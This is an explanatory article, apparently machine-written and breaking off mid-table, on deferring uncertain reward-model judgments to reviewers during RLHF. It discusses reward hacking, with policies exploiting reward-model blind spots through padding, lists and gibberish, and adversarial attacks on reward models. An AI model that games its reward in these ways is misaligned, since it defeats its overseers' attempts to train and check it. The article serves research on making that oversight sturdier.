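# Routing uncertain reward judgments to human reviewers during reinforcement learning

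## Reward models, reinforcement learning and the decision to defer

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its answers. People compare pairs of answers, and a second model, called the reward model, learns to predict which one they will choose. Training then adjusts the language model, called the policy, so that its answers score well with the reward model. Paul Christiano and colleagues popularised the method in 2017, and it soon became the main way of finetuning language models before release, as Casper, Davies and colleagues noted in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023).

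Training uses a reward model because it needs far more judgments than people can supply. Some of the reward model's judgments are unreliable. Deferral means handing such a judgment to a reviewer, usually a person, and the router is the rule that picks which judgments to hand over. Few published systems have people reviewing judgments during training, so much of what researchers know about deferral comes from related work on labelling data, evaluating finished models and reading medical scans.

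### From comparisons to rewards

Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give an example of reward model training data from PRISM, a dataset of conversations between language models and 1,500 people in 75 countries. Someone asked who the South African president is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma", and another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions can change. The person preferred the Ramaphosa answer. The comparison itself records that choice but not how much better the answer was.

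To turn choices into scores, most reward models rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons. It supposes that every answer has a hidden reward r, and that the difference between two rewards fixes the probability of each choice:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

When two answers receive equal rewards, the reward model assigns each a 50% probability of being the one a person prefers. A lead of 1 raises the higher-scoring answer's probability to 73%, a lead of 2 to 88% and a lead of 3 to 95%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For each comparison, the penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the answer the person chose. If the model assigned an answer 88%, the penalty is 0.13 if the person chose that answer and 2.13 if they chose the other. The reward model is usually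 a pretrained language model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number.

The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding 5 to every score for a given prompt changes no prediction. This matters for deferral because two reward models can give the same answer quite different scores and still agree about every comparison. For this reason, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, measure uncertainty on pairs of answers rather than on single scores.

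Once the reward model exists, the policy generates several answers to each new prompt and the reward model scores them. A common form of update works from each answer's advantage, which is its average lead over the other answers to the same prompt:

advantage of answer i = average, over the other answers j, of r(i) − r(j)

Training raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of the rest. The advantage depends only on differences between pairs of answers, so a reviewer's verdict on one pair can replace the reward model's figure for that pair while the rest of training runs unchanged.

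The training objective usually also subtracts a penalty for distance from the starting model. This distance is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Liu and colleagues explain that without the penalty, the policy may drift away from the starting model and exploit weaknesses in the reward model.

### Why errors grow as the policy moves

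Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured that drift. Human labels in the quantity they needed were too expensive, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters took the place of the human, and smaller reward models learned from its choices. The large model's scores were the "gold" standard. Write d for the square root of the KL divergence between the policy and its starting point. Under reinforcement learning the gold score followed

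gold score = d (α − β log d)

with α and β depending on such things as the size of the reward model. Setting the slope to zero puts the peak at d = e^(α/β − 1). Beyond it the smaller reward model's score went on rising while the gold score fell. This is reward hacking: scoring well on the reward model without doing what people wanted. The KL penalty was little help in these runs. It stopped the drift earlier, but at any given distance the gold score was about the same with or without it, a result that Gao and colleagues thought might be sensitive to their settings.

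This happens because the reward model was trained on pairs of answers from the starting policy but must score answers from a policy that has since changed. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows that more data from the starting policy does not fix the problem. If a reward model cannot represent human preferences perfectly, the best fit to the old answers is generally not the best fit to the new ones, however many old answers it is trained on. In a toy problem with a two-dimensional action and a known reward, the reward model ranked pairs from the starting policy accurately but quickly lost accuracy as the policy changed, and the true reward rose at first and then fell.

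Optimisation makes the reward model's errors worse because training pushes the policy toward whatever scores highly, including answers the reward model overrates. Casper and colleagues write that the region where the reward model is inaccurate is "precisely where the policy will learn to go".

A good score on a fixed test set is little assurance that a reward model will train a policy well. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) points out that benchmarks measure accuracy on answers from other sources, whereas training applies the reward model only to the current policy's answers. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) tested this on creative writing by comparing reward models that reason in writing before a verdict with ones that output only the verdict. The reasoning models were more accurate on fixed pairs of stories at every size,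 but in seven of eight matched settings the verdict-only models produced the policy with the higher peak rating. One policy trained with a 4-billion-parameter reasoning model rose to a rating of 803, then fell to 501 by step 460. At that step, a policy whose reward model had received no training for the task was rated 542. The ratings come from a 32-billion-parameter model that agrees with Reddit votes on 79% of story pairs, so they only approximate human opinion and may reflect that model's quirks.

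At least one reward model has stayed fairly well calibrated during a run, meaning that its stated confidence roughly matched how often it was right. A reward model that stayed calibrated throughout would make routing much easier. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) logged the true correctness of all 25,600 answers that a small policy produced during each run. The reward's stated probability differed from the real success rate by 0.074 on average, compared with 0.141 for a conventional judge built on the same model. Neither had been calibrated on that policy's answers. The average reward also stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy for all 100 steps, so there was no sign of reward hacking. However, this was a short run on questions with an answer key. Without an answer key, checking calibration on the policy's current answers requires someone to judge a sample of them.

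The usual fix is also to collect new judgments. Casper and colleagues describe a cycle in which developers collect new preference labels after some number of training rounds and refit the reward model. Doing this too often wastes labels, but waiting too long lets the policy move to outputs that the reward model scores unreliably. Ackermann and colleagues avoided new labels by giving more weight to old comparisons that resemble the current policy's output. On a summarisation task, retraining once this way raised the policy's win rate from 62.9% to 71.4%, and retraining again raised it to 73.6%, as judged by a larger reward model. An old dataset can therefore still be useful, though it can't supply human opinions about answers that nobody has seen.

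Labelling more pairs at random is a slow way to get those opinions. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that the achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of either the logarithm of the number of comparisons or the permitted KL divergence, whichever is smaller. Their experiments, which select among finished answers and do not train a policy, fit the same curve. If that rate held exactly, doubling the gain that 1,000 comparisons can support would take 1,000 to the fourth power, or a trillion. However, the theorem assumes that pairs are chosen without any knowledge of their rewards, and Aouad and colleagues leave adaptive collection to future work. Deferral is a form of adaptive collection, because it spends human effort on the pairs where the reward model looks weakest.

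### The deferral loop

One round of training with deferral runs as follows.

1. The policy generates several responses to each prompt in a batch.
2. The reward model judges them, either with a score for each response or with a prediction for each pair.
3. A further calculation attaches an uncertainty to each judgment. It may be the disagreement among several separately trained reward models, or the distance between the new pair and the reward model's training data.
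4. The router compares the uncertainty with a threshold. Below the threshold the reward model's judgment stands. Above it, the pair goes to the reviewer.
5. The reviewer's verdict replaces the reward model's in the advantage formula, and the optimiser updates the policy.
6. In some designs the verdict also joins the preference dataset, and developers retrain the reward model on the enlarged set from time to time.

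Xu and colleagues used steps 1 to 5 in a real training run, with an AI judge as the reviewer. An AI judge is a language model instructed to evaluate responses, and it is usually slower and more accurate than a reward model. For each pair of responses, their judge decided that the first was better, the second was better, or the two were tied.

Steps 5 and 6 have different effects. If a verdict is used only in the update, it corrects one judgment, and the reward model will make the same mistake on the next similar pair. Adding the verdict to the training data can correct many related judgments, but requires retraining the reward model. The choice also affects the reviewers' workload. Xu and colleagues found higher uncertainty on benchmark pairs unlike the training data than on pairs from the training source. If a policy's outputs also drift away from the training data and nobody retrains the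 reward model, a fixed threshold will send more and more pairs to review. A team with a fixed number of reviewers would have to keep raising the threshold, accepting judgments late in training that it would have deferred at the start.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

Suppose the reward model gives each of two answers a 50% chance of being the preferred one. The prompt may concern an obscure programming language, with almost nothing similar in the training data. Or the answers may be two competent poems, one rhymed and one in free verse, and people are evenly divided between them. The probability is the same in both cases, but a human reviewer is much more useful for the programming question.

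More data could reduce epistemic uncertainty, which comes from too little relevant training data, but it cannot remove aleatoric uncertainty, which lies in the judgment itself, as with the poems. *RewardUQ* (2026) observes that standard reward models output only a point score and so neglect epistemic uncertainty. An uncertainty-aware reward model adds an upper and a lower bound, and a wide gap between them indicates that relevant training data is scarce. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) measures epistemic uncertainty as the variance across an ensemble of value estimates and aleatoric uncertainty as the spread among several annotators who rate the same case. The aleatoric measure is expensive because it needs repeated human ratings, and most preference datasets have only one label per pair.

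Aleatoric uncertainty is substantial in this field. Casper and colleagues cite three well-known RLHF projects in which agreement between annotators, or between annotators and researchers, ranged from 63% to 77%. Some of the disagreement must come from carelessness, which better labelling could remove. Much of it is more structured. According to *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026), repeated ratings of the same input often fall into clusters or opposite camps instead of scattering slightly around an average. The Bradley-Terry formula models a simpler kind of disagreement, treating each label as a weighted coin toss. When Aouad and colleagues drew 300,000 labels from it, 33.6% favoured the option with the lower reward.

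Xu and colleagues route judgments to a stronger judge based only on epistemic uncertainty. They argue that a stronger judge may have learned things the reward model did not, but cannot settle a question on which people disagree.

### Chow's rule and the coverage curve

Chow's rule for when a classifier should decline a case dates from 1970, long before RLHF. As stated in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021), the rule is to predict when the expected penalty for error is below the penalty for rejection, and to reject when it is above. For a comparison between two answers, suppose the penalty for a wrong judgment is 1 and p is the probability that the likelier answer is the preferred one. The expected penalty for keeping the case is then 1 − p. If the penalty for a review is 0.2, the reward model should keep every case in which p exceeds 0.8. *Classification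 with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the decision is the same whether p is 0.88 or 0.96. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives a more general form of the rule, in which the penalty for review can vary from case to case.

Chow's rule is optimal only when the probability p is exact, and *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) states that exact probabilities are not available in practice. If a reward model reports 90% confidence on cases it gets right 70% of the time, it will keep all of them at a review cost of 0.2. With the correct probability, the rule would have sent them all to review.

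A router's performance can be described by its coverage, the share of judgments the automated system keeps, and its selective risk, the error rate on those judgments. Instead of specifying a cost, a team can cap the selective risk and keep as many cases as the cap allows, or fix the coverage and minimize the selective risk. Franc and colleagues prove that all these formulations lead to the same kind of rule: order the cases by expected error and reject those beyond a cut-off, choosing randomly among ties where necessary. A team that can review 200 of every 1,000 comparisons needs only the right ordering, since it can defer the 200 most uncertain pairs even if the probabilities are badly off, whereas a team that sets its threshold from a cost needs accurate probabilities.

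A coverage-accuracy curve shows how well uncertainty ranks judgments by their likelihood of error. The most uncertain judgments are progressively dropped, and accuracy on the rest is plotted against the share that remains. Accuracy rises as coverage shrinks if uncertainty tracks error, and stays flat if uncertainty is noise. Xu and colleagues tested their reward model on two standard benchmarks, without training a policy, and found that accuracy tended to fall as uncertainty rose.

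### A worked example

Suppose a reward model judges 1,000 comparisons. It has low uncertainty on 800 of them and gets 10% of those wrong, which makes 80 errors. It has high uncertainty on the other 200 and gets 40% wrong, which makes another 80. Its accuracy is 84% at full coverage and 90% at 80% coverage, so the uncertainty measure does identify comparisons the model is more likely to get wrong. A router then sends the 200 uncertain comparisons to a reviewer.

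| | Errors on the 800 | Errors on the 200 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deferral | 80 | 80 | 160 |
| Reviewer errs on 25% of the 200 | 80 | 50 | 130 |
| Reviewer errs on 45% of the 200 | 80 | 90 | 170 |

The same router and threshold help in one scenario and do harm in the other. Selective risk is 10% in both because it excludes the reviewer's judgments. Deferral breaks even when the reviewer's error rate on the deferred cases is 40%, the same as the reward model's. High uncertainty therefore justifies deferral only if the reviewer is more accurate than the reward model on those cases.

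Even careful reviewers can have an error rate of 45%. Suppose that "correct" means the answer most people prefer, and that people split 55 to 45 on the deferred pairs. A careful reviewer drawn at random from that population will disagree with the majority 45% of the time. A majority vote of five such reviewers still errs about 41% of the time, which is slightly worse than the reward model and costs five times as much as a single review. A reviewer's record on ordinary comparisons is a poor guide to their error rate on deferred pairs, because people agree on most ordinary comparisons.

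Separating the two kinds of uncertainty helps. Suppose 100 of the 200 uncertain pairs are unfamiliar, because the training data held few like them, and the other 100 are divisive, because people disagree about them. The reward model errs on 40% of each group, while the reviewer errs on 10% of the unfamiliar pairs and 45% of the divisive ones. Deferring all 200 leaves 80 + 10 + 45 = 135 errors, where the 80 are errors on pairs outside the 200. Deferring only the unfamiliar pairs leaves 80 + 10 + 40 = 130 errors, with half as many reviews.

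Reviewers never see the 80 errors among the confident judgments. These make up half of all errors without deferral, and 80 of the remaining 130 with the better reviewer. They matter more in reinforcement learning because a policy can learn to produce more of the answers that the reward model confidently overrates. If that happens, the 10% error rate from the start of training no longer holds. Ensembles catch some of these cases but leave blind spots that a policy can exploit, according to *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026).

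Chow's rule can absorb the reviewer's mistakes if the cost of review includes them. With a wrong judgment again costing 1, deferral pays when

reward model's chance of error > reviewer's chance of error + price of the review

For the reviewer who errs on 25%, the margin is 0.40 − 0.25 = 0.15, so a review is worthwhile if it costs less than 15% of the cost of a wrong judgment. At that margin, 200 reviews remove 30 errors, or one error for nearly every seven reviews. For the reviewer who errs on 45%, the margin is negative, so even a free review isn't worthwhile. The reward model's uncertainty helps estimate only the model's own chance of error. The reviewer's chance of error has to be estimated from past cases in which someone recorded both the reviewer's answer and the right one, as in CoDoC, a medical system that learns when a clinician will do better than the model.

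## Disagreement among reward models as the trigger for review

Asking people about cases where reward models disagree dates back to the start of modern RLHF. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second clips and chose the better clip in each pair, usually within three to five seconds. Training continued as they answered, making this one of the few systems with people inside the training loop.

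The ensemble had three reward models, each trained on its own random sample of the recorded comparisons, drawn with replacement. To choose the next questions, the system drew ten times as many pairs of clips as it would show the contractors, computed each model's prediction for every pair, and kept the pairs on which the predictions varied most. The system added the contractors' answers to the reward models' training data (step 6 of the deferral loop) but did not use them to replace the rewards for those clips (step 5).

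Christiano and colleagues compared this rule with choosing pairs at random, using simulated answers computed from each task's true reward, 700 per robot task and 5,500 per Atari game. In some tasks, they report, choosing by disagreement made performance worse. They call the variance a crude approximation and would ideally have chosen questions by the expected value of the information in the answer. The two criteria can favor different questions. For instance, the models might disagree most about odd clips that the agent will never produce again, and an answer about those would do little to improve them.

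In another experiment, people answered all the questions at the start of training. The reward models then captured only part of the true reward, and the agents learned behavior that scored well on the models but not on the true reward. Some Pong agents, for example, learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so they played extremely long rallies.

A later comparison favoured disagreement. In *Uni-RLHF*, Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) collected 100 crowdsourced labels with each of three selection rules, then used the resulting reward models to train policies on recorded behaviour. The disagreement rule started with 20 random pairs, trained an ensemble on them, added the 40 pairs on which the ensemble's members disagreed most, retrained, and added 40 more. The entropy rule chose pairs whose predicted outcome was closest to 50/50. On the scale below, random behaviour scores 0 and an expert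 scores 100.

| Task | Random | Disagreement | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot in a maze | 46.95 | 64.43 | 62.69 |
| One-legged hopping robot | 42.75 | 63.28 | 44.53 |

These are averages over three training runs on only two tasks, and the maze row may contain a copying error. Its random-selection result is identical, including the margin of error, to one that Yuan and colleagues report elsewhere for a different training algorithm, and its entropy result also appears in their main benchmark. The hopping robot is therefore the safer comparison.

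The number of candidate pairs may explain part of the difference between studies. In a maze experiment in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023), six people labelled 100 pairs each, and the reward models learned from 15 selected pairs. Selecting pairs at random worked slightly better than selecting them by disagreement when the candidates were one person's 100 pairs, and slightly worse when they were all 600. Selecting by disagreement was consistently better on the full dataset, which had orders of magnitude more candidates. Reinforcement learning produces new candidates with every batch, which should favour selecting by disagreement.

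### Measuring disagreement on pairs

Suppose several reward models judge answers A and B. For each model i, the Bradley-Terry formula turns the difference between its two scores into a probability pᵢ that a person would prefer A. The disagreement is the variance of those probabilities:

disagreement = average over the models of (pᵢ − average p)²

If three models have differences of 2, 1 and −1, their probabilities are 88%, 73% and 27%, which average 63%. The variance is 0.068 and the standard deviation is 0.26. The average alone looks like a mild preference for A, but one of the three models ranks A lower.

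The next three models show why measuring the spread of the scores for each answer, instead of using pairs, fails.

| | Score for A | Score for B | Difference | Probability that A wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 73% |
| Model 2 | 7 | 6 | 1 | 73% |
| Model 3 | −3 | −4 | 1 | 73% |

The scores for each answer have a standard deviation of 4.1, yet the models agree exactly about the pair. A router that measured disagreement on each answer separately would send this pair to review unnecessarily, and it could also miss disputes. If the models scored another pair (0.5, −0.5), (−0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, −0.5), the standard deviation for each answer would be only 0.47, but one model would prefer a different answer from the other two.

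This happens because each model's scores for a prompt can include an arbitrary constant, which Bradley-Terry training does not fix. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) points out that this also makes an ensemble's minimum or median meaningless. In the table, Model 3 gives the lowest score to both answers, so taking the minimum would use only Model 3's scores for this prompt. The paper's remedy is a small training penalty on the square of the two scores' sum, which would pull all three models' scores towards (0.5, −0.5). Shifting each model's scores to an overall average of zero is not enough, because it subtracts one number per model, whereas the arbitrary constant can change from prompt to prompt. Reward models that read both answers together and output a probability avoid the problem.

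Even on pairs, which cases the router flags depends on whether it compares probabilities or raw score differences. If one model scores A 3 points above B and another scores it 8 points above, the differences are far apart, but both models give A a very high probability of winning (95% and 99.97%). Two models with differences of 0.5 and −0.5 are closer in score but pick different winners. A router meant to catch wrong winners should therefore use probabilities. Raw differences are useful if the size of the lead feeds into the advantage, because a lead of 8 then changes the policy more than a lead of 3.

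Reward models can agree and still be uncertain. If two models both give A a 50% chance, their disagreement is zero. If one gives 95% and the other 5%, the average is still 50% but the disagreement is large. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) describes a robot that chooses its questions by expected information gain, which is the uncertainty of the averaged prediction minus the average uncertainty of the individual predictions. The gain is 0.71 bits for the models at 95% and 5%, and zero for the two at 50%. A pair scores highly when each model is confident but the models contradict one another. The entropy rule also picks pairs for which every model gives even odds, which may be why it barely beat random selection on the hopping robot.

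### Why an ensemble can agree and be wrong

A reward model's score for an answer has three parts:

score from model i = true reward + error shared by all models + model i's own error

The true reward and the shared error are the same for every model, so they cancel when the router compares models. Disagreement measures only the errors that differ between models, however many models the ensemble has. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves a similar result about training on an ensemble's average: if the models share a bias, the ensemble converges on the policy that suits the biased reward.

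Eisenstein and colleagues had already found such errors in practice. They pretrained five copies of a language model at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and finetuned each copy five times to get 25 reward models per task and size. The 25 models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data. At the largest size, they averaged 71.4% on summaries of Reddit posts, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But they disagreed about answers chosen for their high scores. Given 16 candidate answers, two models pretrained with different seeds gave their highest scores to different answers more than half the time, and disagreement tended to grow during reinforcement learning.

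Disagreement rises as the policy moves away from familiar answers, which makes it useful for routing. However, some of the policies' worst behaviors produced no disagreement among the reward models. In the training data for a helpful assistant, about 8% of answers had a list format. After reinforcement learning against the ensemble, about 50% did, and training against three of its members separately gave the same result. Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied more of the original post. Summaries trained for factual consistency became shorter and left out numbers.

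Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between better and worse answers but underestimate it far from the training data, where all the models may extrapolate in the same wrong direction. Their runs had no human reviewers, but a router based on disagreement would probably not have flagged the lists, since every model scored them highly.

Making the reward models more different helps to some extent. When Eisenstein and colleagues used reward models to pick the best of many summaries, a single model's choices beat the starting policy's summaries 85.3% of the time on average. An ensemble with one shared pretraining run reached 87.3%, and one with five separate pretraining runs reached 90%. These win rates come from a larger reward model trained on the same data, which may share some of the smaller models' errors. Separate pretraining also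 takes a lot of compute. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) needed less compute because they finetuned one pretrained model five times with different random seeds. They used the full dataset each time because models trained on less data perform worse.

### Searching for errors with disagreement

More recent work uses disagreement between reward models to train a policy to find their mistakes. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) introduced Adv-RM, which rewards a policy for answers that one reward model scores above the average for ordinary answers and another scores very low.

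One experiment tested whether disagreement between two reward models trained with different seeds was related to answer quality, using a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judgment. On ordinary answers, the correlation between disagreement and quality was −0.05, practically zero. On answers from an adversarial policy, where disagreement was much higher, it was −0.70. Small differences in disagreement were mostly noise, but large values tended to indicate lower quality. This favours a high routing threshold, so that reviewers spend their time on extreme cases.

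Bukharin and colleagues attacked three leading reward models with 27, 70 and 340 billion parameters, and four people judged 50 pairs of answers for each method of attack. An attack succeeded if the reward model preferred the adversarial answer and the people preferred the ordinary one, which happened in 100%, 83% and 79% of cases respectively. The smallest model gave high scores to answers that merely repeated the prompt, the middle one to long answers containing gibberish, and the largest to answers without punctuation. Most attacks did not transfer to the other reward models, so these were largely errors specific to one model, which disagreement can reveal. The choice of reviewer also mattered, as an AI judge, Llama 405B, confirmed only 24% of the attacks on the 70-billion-parameter model.

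Bukharin and colleagues then added about 1,000 adversarial answers to the training data of smaller reward models. They labelled each one as worse than an ordinary answer to the same prompt, and no reviewer checked the labels. After two rounds, policies could train for about three times as many steps before reward hacking appeared. The process took 672 GPU-hours, compared with 224 for standard RLHF. It can also miss bad answers that all the reward models overrate.

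Disagreement is a useful trigger for review only if it predicts errors. In *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026) tested whether it does, without human participants. They trained five reward models on separate sets of prompts and compared the ensemble's average verdict with that of a language model, which they treated as correct. On 37,614 held-out comparisons, the ensemble's accuracy fell steadily from 92.0% in the tenth with the least disagreement to 59.4% in the tenth with the most.

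The overall error rate was 24.3%, and the most disputed tenth had an error rate of 40.6%. A perfect reviewer who corrected that tenth would lower the overall error rate to 20.2%, compared with 21.9% for correcting a random tenth. Selecting by disagreement would therefore correct about 1.7 times as many errors as selecting at random, but it would still leave about five in six errors uncorrected.

Formenti and colleagues also trained two policies to play a Stackelberg game, in which one player moves first and the other responds. The Leader writes an answer that should leave little room for disagreement. The Follower reads it and writes an alternative that makes the reward models disagree as much as possible. A disagreement threshold that flagged 10% of answer pairs from the untrained policies flagged 33.7% of pairs from the trained ones. In a labelled sample, pairs that were flagged and wrongly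 judged rose from 4.4% to 9.6% of the total, so the game produces more errors for reviewers to correct.

The flagged pairs contained 49.2% of the errors on the trained policies' output. The rest, nearly 10% of all comparisons, stayed below the disagreement threshold even though the Follower was trying to provoke disagreement. The ensemble also made fewer errors on the trained policies' pairs (19.4%) than on the untrained policies' (34.3%), so the game can help find disputed errors but doesn't measure how common errors are. Formenti and colleagues have not yet tested whether correcting these errors produces a better reward model.

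### Errors that never trigger review

Even correct reviews can help spread errors that the router misses. Suppose the policy writes three answers to a prompt. One is sound, one contains gibberish that one of three reward models greatly overrates, and one is padded with lists and overrated by all three models. Without review, each answer's reward is the average of the three models' scores. With review, the router sends a reviewer the two pairs that include the gibberish, and the reviewer correctly rejects it both times. Each verdict counts as a 1-point lead for the other answer.

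| Answer | Scores from the three models | Advantage without review | Advantage with review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 1, 1, 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Gibberish | 5, 0, 1 | 0.5 | −1 |
| Padded | 2, 2, 2 | 0.5 | 1 |

The reviewer made no mistakes, and the sound answer is in a better position than before. But the padded answer's advantage has doubled, because its main rival has gone. The reward models all score the padded answer 1 point above the sound one, so nobody reviews that pair. If this were repeated over many updates, the policy would move towards padded answers while the number of deferrals fell, and that fall could look like progress.

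It is uncertain how often this happens in practice. The Leader in the Stackelberg game was trained only to avoid disagreement, yet the language model that served as the source of truth preferred its answers to those of a policy trained directly on preferences 54.89% of the time. However, the Leader was not trained to get high scores, whereas an ordinary RLHF policy is. The spread of lists in Eisenstein and colleagues' runs is therefore a more relevant example.

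The simplest safeguard is to check a random sample of the judgments that were not sent to reviewers. If 5% of those judgments contain an error that a reviewer would recognise, 100 checks have a 99.4% chance of finding at least one. Another option is an uncertainty measure that grows with distance from the training data, such as the single-model measure that Xu and colleagues use in their router.

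### Lowering the reward instead of asking

An ensemble can also discourage disputed answers without any reviewer. Coste and colleagues introduced this approach to RLHF for language models, comparing three ways of turning an ensemble's scores into a reward:

mean reward = average of the scores

worst-case reward = lowest of the scores

penalised reward = average of the scores − λ × variance of the scores

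The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty. With λ = 0.5, the gibberish answer's score in the table drops from 2 to −0.33, below the sound answer's 1. The padded answer keeps its 2 because its variance is zero, so the penalty, like the router, misses errors that all the reward models share.

Coste and colleagues used a reward model with 7 billion parameters in place of human judgment and built an ensemble from five much smaller ones. They reversed 25% of the training labels to imitate disagreement among annotators. The worst-case and penalised rewards both reduced overoptimisation in reinforcement learning, and adding a weak KL penalty of 0.01 stopped it with no notable loss of performance. Stopping it with a single reward model required a penalty 20 times as strong, which made the final policy considerably worse. Four or five models were enough, and the results did not depend much on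 λ.

The choice of reward also affects how much work a router would create for reviewers. With noisy labels, the variance among the reward models grew about 2.5 times during training on the mean reward, but only by about 20% during training with the variance penalty.

Other results give less support to penalising disagreement. Eisenstein and colleagues trained on human preference data and found that averaging the reward models' scores usually worked as well as more cautious ways of combining them, or nearly as well. No combination they tried eliminated reward hacking. Bukharin and colleagues argue that penalising disagreement may just add noise for ordinary answers, given the correlation of −0.05.

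*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* replaces subtraction with division:

adjusted value = average value / (1 + λ(α × ensemble spread + β × annotator spread))

Here α and β weight the two kinds of uncertainty. The tests used simulated robots and small grid worlds with simulated annotators, and no language models. Some grid squares were traps that gave points for the wrong behaviour. On the largest grid, the method cut trap visits by 93.6%, from 4,289.5 to 274 over the last 100 episodes, while the mean reward fell from 165.87 to 1.23. The paper describes this fall as intended, because the traps had supplied the reward. But reaching the goal was worth 10 points, so a mean of 1.23 suggests that the agent seldom reached it. A separate table gives 141 and 10 trap visits for the same grid size, so the exact numbers are doubtful.

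The formula also works only for positive values. Dividing −4 by 2 gives −2, so uncertainty makes a bad answer look better. Bradley-Terry scores have no fixed zero, so anyone applying the formula to a language model would first have to choose a zero point.

Penalties need several reward models, as a disagreement router does, but they need no reviewers, and training never has to wait for a verdict. Their main drawback is that they lower the score of every disputed answer, including good ones. Suppose the answer with scores of 5, 0 and 1 had been an excellent solution of a kind that only one model had learned to score highly. The penalty would still put its score below the sound answer's, and the policy would learn to avoid it. A reviewer could recognise its quality, and training the other two models on that verdict could teach them to score such solutions highly.

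Deferral keeps such discoveries, but it takes reviewers' time and lets their mistakes into training. A team with few reviewers could send the most disputed pairs to review until its budget runs out and penalise the remaining disputed answers.

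## An uncertainty router inside online reinforcement learning

Deferral during training needs a reviewer who can keep up with the run. Xu and colleagues used an AI judge, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. They trained the policy online, updating it at every step with feedback on responses it had just generated. No people took part, so the experiment is evidence about routing during training but not about human review.

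The router needs no ensemble, because it measures how far a comparison lies from a single reward model's training data.

### A reward model that reads both responses

Xu and colleagues trained a pairwise preference model, which takes the prompt and both responses together as input and outputs one number, an estimate of how much better the first response is than the second. This avoids the arbitrary constant that comes with scoring each response separately. The Bradley-Terry formula still converts the number into a probability. They fine-tuned the model from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, on 6,766 human comparisons.

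A model that reads two responses in sequence may favour one position. To counter this, Xu and colleagues trained on every pair in both orders, with the label reversed. They also ran each new pair in both orders and took half the difference between the two outputs. If the output is 1.4 with A first and −1.0 with B first, A's lead is (1.4 + 1.0) / 2 = 1.2. They averaged the uncertainties from the two orders.

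### Measuring distance from the training data

Inside the reward model, a list of 4,096 numbers, h, represents each comparison. An ordinary reward model multiplies h by learned weights to get the lead. Xu and colleagues replaced this last step with an approximate Gaussian process, a statistical method that predicts from similarity to known examples and becomes less certain far from them. The new layer first converts h into D features, where D is also 4,096:

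φ = √(2/D) × cos(Wh + b)

W and b contain random numbers that stay fixed. Comparisons with similar h get similar features, and comparisons with very different h get nearly unrelated ones. Learned weights then turn the features into a raw lead, g.

After training, one more pass through the data records how well the training comparisons cover each part of the feature space:

Σ⁻¹ = τI + sum over training comparisons of p(1 − p)φφᵀ

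Here p is the probability that the model gives the first response, I is the identity matrix and τ is a small constant, 0.001. The uncertainty of a new comparison is

u = √(1 + λφᵀΣφ)

with λ = 10. The term φᵀΣφ is small where many training comparisons have similar features and large where few do, so u starts at 1 and grows with unfamiliarity.

To get a sense of the scale of u, suppose n training comparisons had exactly the same features as the new one, with φ of length 1, and the model gave each of them even odds. Then u is almost exactly √(1 + 40/n), which is 1.40 for n = 42 and 1.20 for n = 91. Real comparisons overlap only partly, but these values span most of the range in which Xu and colleagues set their thresholds.

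The final lead is g/u. Dividing by u never changes the winner, but it shrinks the lead on unfamiliar comparisons. At u = 1.4, a raw lead of 2 becomes 1.43, and the probability falls from 88% to 81%. This is like a mild version of the variance penalty on ensembles, and it applies even to pairs the judge never sees.

The formula for u does not include the human labels. If annotators had often picked the longer response for no good reason, the reward model would have learned that bias, but u would still be low for long responses because they are familiar. An ensemble trained on the same labels would probably miss the error too.

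The extra layer reduced accuracy only slightly, from 80.1% with an ordinary last layer to 79.3%, on held-out human comparisons. However, u is a weak predictor of errors. Its correlation with accuracy was −0.21 on one benchmark and −0.23 on another, according to the conference poster by Xu and colleagues.

### One prompt through the update

The policy wrote four responses to each prompt, which makes six pairs. When a pair's u exceeded the threshold, DeepSeek-R1 compared the two responses for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity, verbosity and safety, reasoning in writing before giving a verdict. A win counted as a lead of 2, a loss as −2 and a tie as 0. A lead of 2 corresponds to an 88% probability that the winning response is better, so this scoring treats the judge as reliable but not infallible.

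Suppose a prompt asks for a short program and the threshold is 1.30. Response A is correct but plain, B has a mistake, C is polished but also has a mistake, and D is incomplete. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| Pair | Reward model's lead | u | Judge's verdict | Lead used in training |
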